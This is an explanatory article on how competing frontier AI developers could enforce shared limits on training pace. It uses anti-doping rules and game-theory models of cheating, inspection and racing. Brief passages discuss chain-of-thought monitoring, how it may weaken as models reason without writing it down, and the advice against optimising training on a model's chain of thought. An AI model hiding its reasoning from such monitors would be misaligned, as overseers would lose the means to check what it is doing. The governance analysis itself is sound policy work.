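# Enforcing shared restrictions on AI development across competing developers

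## The restrictions under discussion and the parts of an enforcement regime

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which compete with one another. A shared restriction is a limit on training or capability practices that several such companies accept together. A company defects when it breaks the limit, openly or secretly, while others keep it. During 2026 executives and staff at these companies began publicly calling for such limits, usually under the name of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Companies may want such a limit even if no one could hold their rivals to it.

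### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff then use the model inside the company, often for some time before it is released to customers.

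Most of this happens out of public view, and the companies' older safety policies barely covered it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in September that those policies dealt mainly with deploying finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A limit that applies only at release does not restrict training or internal use.

The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the threshold in a regulatory proposal Anthropic made earlier in 2026. According to The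 Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read this text, called the chain of thought, for evidence of what a model was trying to do. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said this monitoring could work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down.

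The case for a common limit starts from the ability of current AI models to write software and run experiments, which lets them do part of the work of building their successors. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build the next, with ever less human involvement. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a small closed loop of a related kind. In October Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits by proposing a design, taking feedback from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds. The example involves quantum circuits rather than AI models, and it does not show how fast a loop of AI research would run. If such a loop does run fast, the people responsible for examining each new model will have less time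 to do it. A company that worries about this can keep its newest model out of its own research, but it then gives up the added speed while its rivals keep theirs.

### The statements of 2026

In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. They wrote that the world lacks those tools and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines added that he would like the companies to start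 designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, later summarized the plan in three steps. Companies would take in embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access; democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI; and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Amodei also ranked possible agreements between governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He expected testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the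 agreement closest to pacing, to be harder still.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*), and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. In a longer post he insisted that pacing does not mean stopping. He also disclosed that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially. Free Press Journal reported his view that companies could begin without legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that government was most clearly needed for international coordination. Elon Musk of xAI agreed that development needs to slow, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing". Google scientist Stephanie Chan had already counted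 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in July among the leaders who publicly support the ability to slow down.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page document at the White House. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Amodei, Brockman and Musk. Infosecurity Magazine calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives the title of the signed text as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londoño (2026) discussed it under that name two weeks later in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Both names refer to the September agreement, since the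 date, signatories and four commitments are the same.

Under the accord each company undertakes to

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
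- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they turn up.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord does not limit how large a model a company may train, how fast it may train the next one, or what it may use a new model for, and it creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", but the text says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". At least two signatories were hostile to slowing down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Trump had dismissed the executives' fears as hoaxes and Huang had called them a distraction. Huang proposed instead that AI companies should answer for any damage their systems do.

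On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers in his second essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the law's elements: risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, said the same day that Amodei's proposal was not enough.

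In their statement of the same day, Altman and Brockman instead call for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before a developer passes each capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

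On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories and settled some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement that CNA (2026) reported.

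### Pauses, promises and enforced limits

Much of this record of slowing down consists of companies acting alone. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and started a trial in which it keeps each frontier-advancing model out of capability research for 14 days after training. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a remark quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These unilateral pauses are decent evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of caution. But a company that declares its own pause also sets the length and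 can end it at any time, and its rivals take on no obligation in return. The Tribune, citing the Washington Post, noted that both companies also kept releasing advanced models after the September calls to slow down.

In a parallel promise, by contrast, several companies make the same commitment at the same time, and each is responsible for keeping its own. The accord is a promise of this kind, and it has precedents. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised safe and transparent development "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), developers promised to keep risks below thresholds set in advance and to hold themselves to this through internal accountability and governance frameworks. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* covers the latest promise,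 reported on 4 December 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development. The 2023 commitments were intended as a stopgap until regulation arrived, whereas the accord, three years later, treats regulation as something that may make sense over time.

A restriction is enforced only if someone other than the company can detect a breach and penalize it. Nothing signed in 2026 meets that standard for the pace of training. Amodei does not claim otherwise, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that line with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, then applies the same doubt to Amodei's own proposals. He points out that the major developers already test their models and bring in third parties to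 do so, and that this does not make the tests enforceable.

### What a regime has to contain

The best-known regime in which rivals submit to common testing is anti-doping in sport. Athletes have a reason to take drugs that make them faster and a reason to want their competitors off them. Sports bodies deal with this through a common rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, which the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) maintains. Testers collect urine and blood samples, sometimes without warning, and laboratories check them for prohibited substances. Liability is strict, so a prohibited substance in the sample counts as a breach whether or not the athlete meant to take it. Athletes who break the rules can lose results and face a ban. Athletes don't have to trust one another's word under this regime, but its effectiveness depends on how well the tests detect doping.

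Taken apart, an arrangement of this sort has seven components, and the accord supplies some of them much better than others.

1. Developers need a reason to comply. For a company that wants a limit only if its rivals keep it too, most of that reason is confidence that they do, which is what OpenAI says it lacks.

2. The rule has to be one that an outsider can check. "Robust internal controls" leaves a great deal to the judgement of the company that runs them. A required report can have the same weakness: Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a developer determined to game it would find difficult.

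3. Somebody has to be able to detect a breach. Verification is the general name for the means by which one party checks that another is keeping a restriction. The accord provides for an external auditor, but the company picks and hires it.

4. Breaches need penalties large enough to matter to companies of this size. The four commitments come with none.

5. Some authority has to run the tests and judge the results. Under the accord the reviewing body is a committee of the company's own board. The signatories have also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). The White House task force can call the companies to a meeting, but the four commitments give it no power to overrule them.

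6. The law has to permit the arrangement. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product can fall foul of antitrust law, even when their motive is safety.

7. The members need an answer to outsiders, since a limit that binds six companies may simply hand the lead to a seventh. Chinese state media made the point about the September proposals when they remarked, as Tom's Hardware reported, that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global."

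## Why a developer would break a limit it wants others to keep

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) interpret this exchange to mean that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

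Even if both men are sincere, their companies can still break such a limit. Much of what a developer gains from a shared restriction comes from its rivals' restraint, while the burden comes from its own. If it can stop holding back and still benefit from its rivals' restraint, it has a reason to defect.

### Doping as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem a prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Eric Chwang uses it to explain doping in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned* (2012). Drugs improve an athlete's performance but harm him, and the competitive advantage disappears once his rivals take them too. His first choice is therefore to be the only one who dopes. His second is that nobody dopes, his third is that everybody does, and his last is that he alone abstains. In the table, 4 is the best outcome and 1 is the worst, and the athlete's ranking comes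 before his rival's.

| | Rival abstains | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Athlete dopes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival abstains, doping raises the athlete's payoff from 3 to 4. If the rival dopes, it raises his payoff from 1 to 2. He therefore dopes either way, and so does the rival, which leaves each with 2 when both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither doped. Chwang concludes that sports bodies should ban doping because all the athletes prefer a ban to unrestricted doping. He assumes that a ban is enforceable and sets aside whether tests work.

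The argument depends on the competition being what Chwang calls a positional treadmill, where everybody spends more and nobody gets ahead. He contrasts athletes with musicians who take beta-blockers to calm their nerves. Listeners care how well the music is played, so if every musician improves, the effort isn't wasted. AI developers look more like the musicians, since customers get a better product even when all the companies advance together. A developer's reason to want a common limit therefore has to come mostly from the chance that fast development harms the developer as well as everyone else, so its estimate of that chance matters a great deal.

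Chwang also considers drugs that are safe in small doses, such as erythropoietin, a hormone that raises the red blood cell count. He expects that athletes allowed to use a little will keep raising the dose to dangerous levels to stay competitive. A shared restriction on AI could weaken in the same way. If one company cuts a few days off a waiting period, its rivals have a reason to cut more.

### The penalty that makes one breach unprofitable

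Suppose a developer can gain an amount g by breaking a limit once. With probability p somebody discovers and proves the breach, and the developer then forfeits the gain and pays a penalty s. With probability 1 − p it keeps the gain. Its expected profit from cheating is (1 − p)g − ps. Compliance pays at least as well when that figure is zero or less, which gives

s ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

For a gain g of $10 billion, the penalty s must reach $40 billion if the detection probability p is 0.2, and $10 billion if it is 0.5. These figures assume that the authority can take the gain back, as sports bodies can when they strip an athlete of a medal. A developer can delete a forbidden model, but its researchers will remember what they learned from training it, and the model may already have written code for its successor. If the developer keeps the whole gain even when caught, the expected profit becomes g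 − ps and the penalty has to be at least g/p.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed if the developer forfeits the gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $190 billion | $200 billion |
| 0.2 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.9 | $1.1 billion | $11.1 billion |

Taking back a developer's gain greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter it when detection is likely. At a detection probability of p = 0.9, a developer that keeps its gain must face ten times the penalty needed for one that loses it. When detection is unlikely, taking back the gain makes little difference, because the penalty has to be enormous either way.

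### Why a higher penalty can mean fewer inspections

So far p has been fixed. In practice somebody decides how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. An inspection game adds that person as a player. The inspector pays c for each inspection and loses d, which is larger than c, if a breach goes undetected. For simplicity, an inspection always catches a breach in time. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

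| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Developer cheats | −s, −c | g, −d |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always complies, the inspector saves money by staying away, but then the developer cheats, which brings the inspector back and makes the developer comply again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options.

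If the inspector inspects with probability q, the developer is indifferent between cheating and complying when (1 − q)g = qs, so q = g/(g + s). If the developer cheats with probability x, the inspector is indifferent when the cost of inspecting equals the expected loss from not inspecting, c = xd, so x = c/d.

A higher penalty makes the inspector check less often but doesn't change how often the developer cheats. Suppose g is $10 billion, an inspection costs $50 million, and a missed breach costs the inspector $1 billion. With a penalty of $10 billion, the inspector checks half the time and the developer cheats 5% of the time. If the penalty rises to $40 billion, the inspector checks only 20% of the time and saves money on inspections, but the developer still cheats 5% of the time. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known.

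This result rests on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's payoffs but chooses without seeing the other's move, and the inspector is free to inspect less often whenever that suits it. If a rule instead commits the inspector to a published frequency slightly above g/(g + s), the developer always complies, and a higher penalty allows full compliance with fewer inspections. Imperfect inspections also change the result. If each inspection catches a breach with a probability below g/(g + s), even constant inspection fails to deter the developer, which always cheats, and a higher penalty could make it comply.

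The ratio c/d deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about fines. An auditor who suffers little from missing a breach has a small d. If d drops from $1 billion to $100 million, the developer in the example cheats 50% of the time instead of 5%, whatever the penalty. Under the September accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on the client for the next contract may have more to lose from finding a breach than from missing one.

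### Punishment by ending the agreement

An agreement among companies might carry no fines. It could still hold if each company expects the others to stop keeping the limit once they discover a breach. In that case, the speed of detection matters more than its probability.

Say that a developer earns v a month while everyone keeps the limit and w a month after the agreement collapses. Cheating adds g a month until the others find out, which takes L months. (This g is a monthly sum, where the earlier one was a single gain.) The discount factor δ is the value today of one dollar next month. The gains from cheating are then worth g(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)), which equals g(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). From month L onwards the developer loses v − w every month, and that is worth δ^L(v − w)/(1 − δ). The factor 1 − δ cancels, and restraint holds if

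δ^L(v − w) ≥ g(1 − δ^L).

If a developer gains as much per month from cheating as it loses per month from collapse, so that v − w = g, the condition is δ^L ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, cheating is then worthwhile only if it goes undetected for more than about 6.6 months. That threshold rises to about 10.4 months if the monthly loss is twice the gain, and falls to about 3.8 months if the loss is half the gain.

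A developer with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 is very impatient. It values a dollar a year from now at 28 cents, which no ordinary interest rate would justify. The factor is more plausible if it also includes the chance, each month, that the technology or the market changes so much that the agreement stops mattering. At δ = 0.95, the limit is 13.5 months.

All of this assumes that the others can still punish the cheat when they find out. In AI they might not be able to. A developer could use its head start to build a model that speeds up its own research, and by month L its rivals could be too far behind for their response to hurt. Let e be the probability that this happens, and let z be the extra monthly profit from such a lead, measured against v. The condition becomes

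(1 − e)δ^L(v − w) ≥ g(1 − δ^L) + eδ^L z.

If δ = 0.9, v − w = g and detection takes three months, restraint holds when no decisive lead is possible, since 0.729 is well above 0.271. If a decisive lead would bring in five times g each month, a little over a 10% chance of gaining one is enough to make restraint fail. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so three months of undetected work could be a large part of a winning lead. People dispute whether any lead in AI would be decisive, and the answer affects this condition more than the exact discount rate does.

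### Models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early formal account of developers who know the danger and race anyway. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model's equilibrium, additional teams and greater enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the paper also finds that the risk increases as the teams know more about each other.

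That result seems to weaken the case for verification, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that it comes from a static game, in which each team decides once how much safety to give up. A team that learns it is behind has a reason to cut corners, and it has no later chance to respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can respond, and transparency about their internal work helps. The two results suggest that the effect of inspection depends on what the inspector reports. Reporting that a rival has broken a limit lets others react, whereas regular updates on how far ahead each company is might mostly encourage those behind to hurry.

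In the second model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed m below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. The effective hazard measures the danger of racing. It is the constant disaster rate that would give a race starting from the safety threshold its actual value.

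- If the effective hazard is below (1 − m)(α − β), pacing can't last, because a firm that races forever does better whatever its rival does.
- Between that value and (1 − m)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − m)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and a race in which both firms always go flat out is not.

In one of the paper's illustrations, α = 2, β = 1 and m = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But suppose one firm has a small lead and its rival will race regardless. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximizing firm will still race.

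Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm keep a new model hidden until it deploys it. In the middle range of risk, firms keep pacing themselves only if this lag is shorter than some cutoff, because a longer lag gives a firm that cheats more time to build a lead. With the same α, β and m, their discount rate of 3 and, for simplicity, a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety, the cutoff is about 0.61 units of time for a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but the two cutoffs can be compared, and cutting the risk by a third shrinks the tolerable delay to about a seventh. Developers who are only moderately worried about disaster would therefore need to learn of a breach almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason for embedded evaluators, who could reveal a company's internal progress before it deploys anything.

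Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows a drawback to fast detection. In its model, a firm that stops developing stops for good, and its rival finds out after a random delay. If detection is very slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. The paper also lets each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof. Monitoring has to get considerably faster before stopping immediately is safe again.

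Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler test. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can make verifiable claims about what the chip has been doing, and they ask when two major powers would stick to an agreement based on it. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1. Winning an unrestricted race has a value of U, and both losing it and a catastrophe have a value of 0. If D is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P the probability that whoever defects first goes on to win, the agreement is stable when

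U × (1 − D) × P < 1.

For U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, cooperation is stable only if P is below 0.74. Quick detection pushes P towards one half, since the other side can start racing almost at once. According to the paper, a working verification system could plausibly keep P below 0.74. The paper also states that cooperation is stable for any P once D exceeds 1/U, but this seems to be a slip. Setting P = 1 in the paper's own inequality gives D > 1 − 1/U. If the prize is worth four times the agreement (U = 4), the catastrophe risk would therefore have to exceed 75%, rather than the 25% implied by the paper's statement.

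The test is very sensitive to U. With D = 0.1 and a defector no more likely to win than its rival, the agreement still fails once U goes above about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise for states, which may care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. They note that an actor who valued extra resources in proportion to their amount would have a U between 2 and 10. A company answerable to its shareholders is probably closer to that kind of actor, so the reassuring example for governments applies poorly to frontier developers.

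*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. The preprint comes from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. In the paper's model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing improves a state's odds of winning but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The central variable, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

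- In Safe Harmony both states pause, because the expected loss from a catastrophe outweighs anything they could win.
- In Preemption both race, because each fears the other's victory more.
- In Trust both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to be the only one pausing.
- In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Their formulas give the boundaries for two equally capable states when the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built (σ = 0.1 in their notation). If its rival pauses, a state also pauses when C is above about 1.6. It pauses against a racing rival only when C is above about 8.9. Between those values the game is one of Trust. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefit, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

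With a capability gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does once C exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard pauses only once C exceeds about 3.6. The range between these values is Subversion. Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, places Amodei's September essay in this range, since Amodei assumes the laggard will keep going and calls for export controls to deny it the chance to catch up. The formulas give some support to Sinha's criticism. A wider gap raises the cost at which the laggard would choose to pause, so such controls could make the laggard less likely to pause voluntarily.

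Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose only once, and their model does not include detection. The thresholds therefore describe when a state would want restraint, but leave open whether it could be confident that its rival was showing restraint too. They expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational.

### Whether fear of catastrophe makes the problem easy

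Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, has argued for years that people exaggerate the difficulty of restraint. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she argues that developers don't need a treaty to avoid building AI that would probably destroy them along with everyone else, because they have no strong economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake. She also lists valuable technologies that the world has held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and gene drives, and infers that economic pressure is weaker than people commonly think.

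Grace (2026) is blunter in a later post, *An easy coordination problem?*. She observes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk to humanity while apparently giving in to an arms race. She asks whether anyone seriously believes that the four couldn't arrange a mutual pause, including how to verify it, if they sat down together and decided they wanted one.

Grace disputes the ranking of outcomes. If a developer thinks racing alone is dangerous enough to be worse than mutual restraint, it ranks mutual restraint first, then racing alone, then a race by all, with restraint alone still last. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A developer in this position would keep an agreement if it were confident enough that the others were keeping it too. If the four outcomes were worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, restraint would be the better choice whenever the developer thought its rival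 was more likely than not to hold back.

Whether developers are in a stag hunt depends on how much danger one company adds by racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They argue that the risks of a race are worse than its supporters admit, so they lower the payoff when both race to 1. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, partly because rivals could steal its model, so they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3. A developer then gains nothing by racing when the other holds back, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

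Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, a developer should race if it sees even a small chance that its rival will. It gets 3 whether or not it races against a rival that holds back, but against a rival that races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The game would be a true stag hunt only if racing alone were strictly worse than mutual restraint. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but reply that no opponent is certain to, and that holding back makes an opponent less likely to race.

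There is also an argument that fear can push the other way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) deals with developers who each trust their own safety work more than their rival's. In its notation V is the value of the prize, I the cost of investing, D the damage from a catastrophe, and π the probability that a developer's AI turns out safe. The advantage of leading over following is

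π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

A developer might value the prize at 100 and the damage from a catastrophe at 1,000, and rate its own chance of a safe result at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8. The prize then gives it a reason to lead worth 90, before costs, and the difference in perceived safety adds another 100. If the developer comes to believe that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the second part doubles to 200, so greater fear gives it a stronger reason to hurry. This undercuts Grace's hope that fear alone would make developers stop. It weakens the case for an agreement much less, because the formula compares leading with following, and a developer would not face that choice under a limit that everybody kept.

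Grace's list of four leaves out some people whose consent a pause would need. Mark Zuckerberg isn't on it, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who signed the September accord, had called the fears a distraction. A company that thinks the danger is small still faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which it gains by breaking the limit whatever the others do. Companies that prefer mutual restraint know this, so their willingness to hold back depends on whether they could catch and punish that company.

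### How developers and scientists have behaved

The most encouraging precedent Grace cites comes from biology. In the mid-1970s, researchers who had begun to combine DNA from different organisms organized a moratorium on some of their own experiments, with no inspection agency to enforce it. The Asilomar conference followed, and then lasting guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

A biologist who ran a forbidden experiment could win credit for it only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach. The chance of detection was therefore probably high even without inspections, and a scientist gained little from a result that had to stay hidden. A few months' head start also would not have let one laboratory shut out all the others. An AI company, by contrast, can use a forbidden model internally for months and profit from it without telling anyone, and it may hope that the resulting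 lead will last.

Voluntary commitments by AI companies have a patchier record. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the company never honoured the commitment. Outsiders could not measure how much computing power the team was getting, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips for other work.

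In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the revised policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change publicly and the pledge bound no other company, so this wasn't defection from a shared restriction, but it does show that Anthropic thought pausing could lose it ground to competitors. The new policy still leaves room for a pause when Anthropic has a comfortable lead and could pause without losing its position.

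Nine months later the same company delayed pretraining its next model, and OpenAI had already paused some training in September. Companies in a pure prisoner's dilemma would have done neither, which counts in Grace's favour. But a developer may also pause because its systems are misbehaving and it fears the consequences for its own business. Restraint for that reason is weak evidence of whether it would keep a limit it privately considered too strict.

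The public endorsements of pacing in September are weaker evidence still. Sinha argues in The New Indian Express that they required no sacrifice. By his account, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company telephoned the President in August to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, and a few weeks later Musk declared that Amodei was right. Anthropic and OpenAI broke no promise by releasing more advanced models after the endorsements. Neither company had agreed to hold back a release, and the leaders who endorsed pacing had not specified a maximum rate of progress.

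## Writing a limit that can be checked

An auditor can't test whether a company is developing AI "at a safe pace". Sports bodies faced a similar problem, since a drug test can't measure unfairness, and they dealt with it by listing the banned drugs. Athletes check the list to see whether they may take a drug, and laboratories use the same list when they test samples.

### How the Prohibited List makes doping testable

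WADA publishes the Prohibited List under the World Anti-Doping Code. It can add a substance that meets any two of three criteria: the substance improves or could improve performance, it endangers or could endanger health, and its use goes against the "spirit of sport". These criteria are open to dispute, so the Code confines debate about them to the drafting of the list. An athlete at a hearing can't defend himself by showing that a listed drug did not make him faster. The panel mostly has to decide whether the drug was in his sample, and under strict liability it does not have to establish what he intended.

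The criteria draw plenty of criticism. Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility* includes the objection that fighters and free climbers may risk serious injury but athletes may not take chemical risks, which looks like a judgement about which kinds of risk belong in sport. It also describes a similar problem with equipment. World Athletics amended its shoe rules in 2020, and the new rules covered, among other things, sole thickness, which nobody objects to in itself but an official can measure with a ruler.

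WADA revises the list at least once a year to respond to new drugs, but athletes can still exploit a drug until WADA adds it. Many took meldonium, a heart drug sold in Russia and some neighbouring countries, while it was allowed, and a wave of positive tests followed when WADA added it to the list.

For most listed substances, including anabolic steroids, any amount in a sample is a breach. This avoids arguments about doses, but as laboratories learn to find smaller traces, more athletes risk a positive test from contaminated food. The runner Shelby Houlihan argued that a pork burrito could have caused her positive test for the steroid nandrolone, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned her for four years. For a few drugs with everyday medical uses, such as the asthma drug salbutamol, the list sets a threshold instead. Patients can then use an inhaler without paperwork, but healthy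 athletes can also take the drug up to the limit.

WADA can't list a drug it has never heard of, so a catch-all clause bans any drug that no government health authority has approved for treating people. The clause covers experimental drugs and drugs designed to evade tests, but it didn't cover meldonium because some countries had approved it.

Finally, an ill athlete can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. Broadly, a committee of doctors must agree that he needs the drug for a diagnosed condition, that it will not take him beyond his normal health, and that no permitted treatment would work. Without exemptions, the list would bar diabetics who inject insulin from competing. But the committee relies heavily on evidence from the athlete's own doctors, which his rivals cannot check because it is medically confidential.

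The proposals for AI are much less finished than this. Most are a sentence or two in an essay and still need definitions, thresholds and exemptions.

### No reward that depends on the chain of thought

The narrowest candidate would forbid developers from rewarding or penalizing a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) similarly advises against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models".

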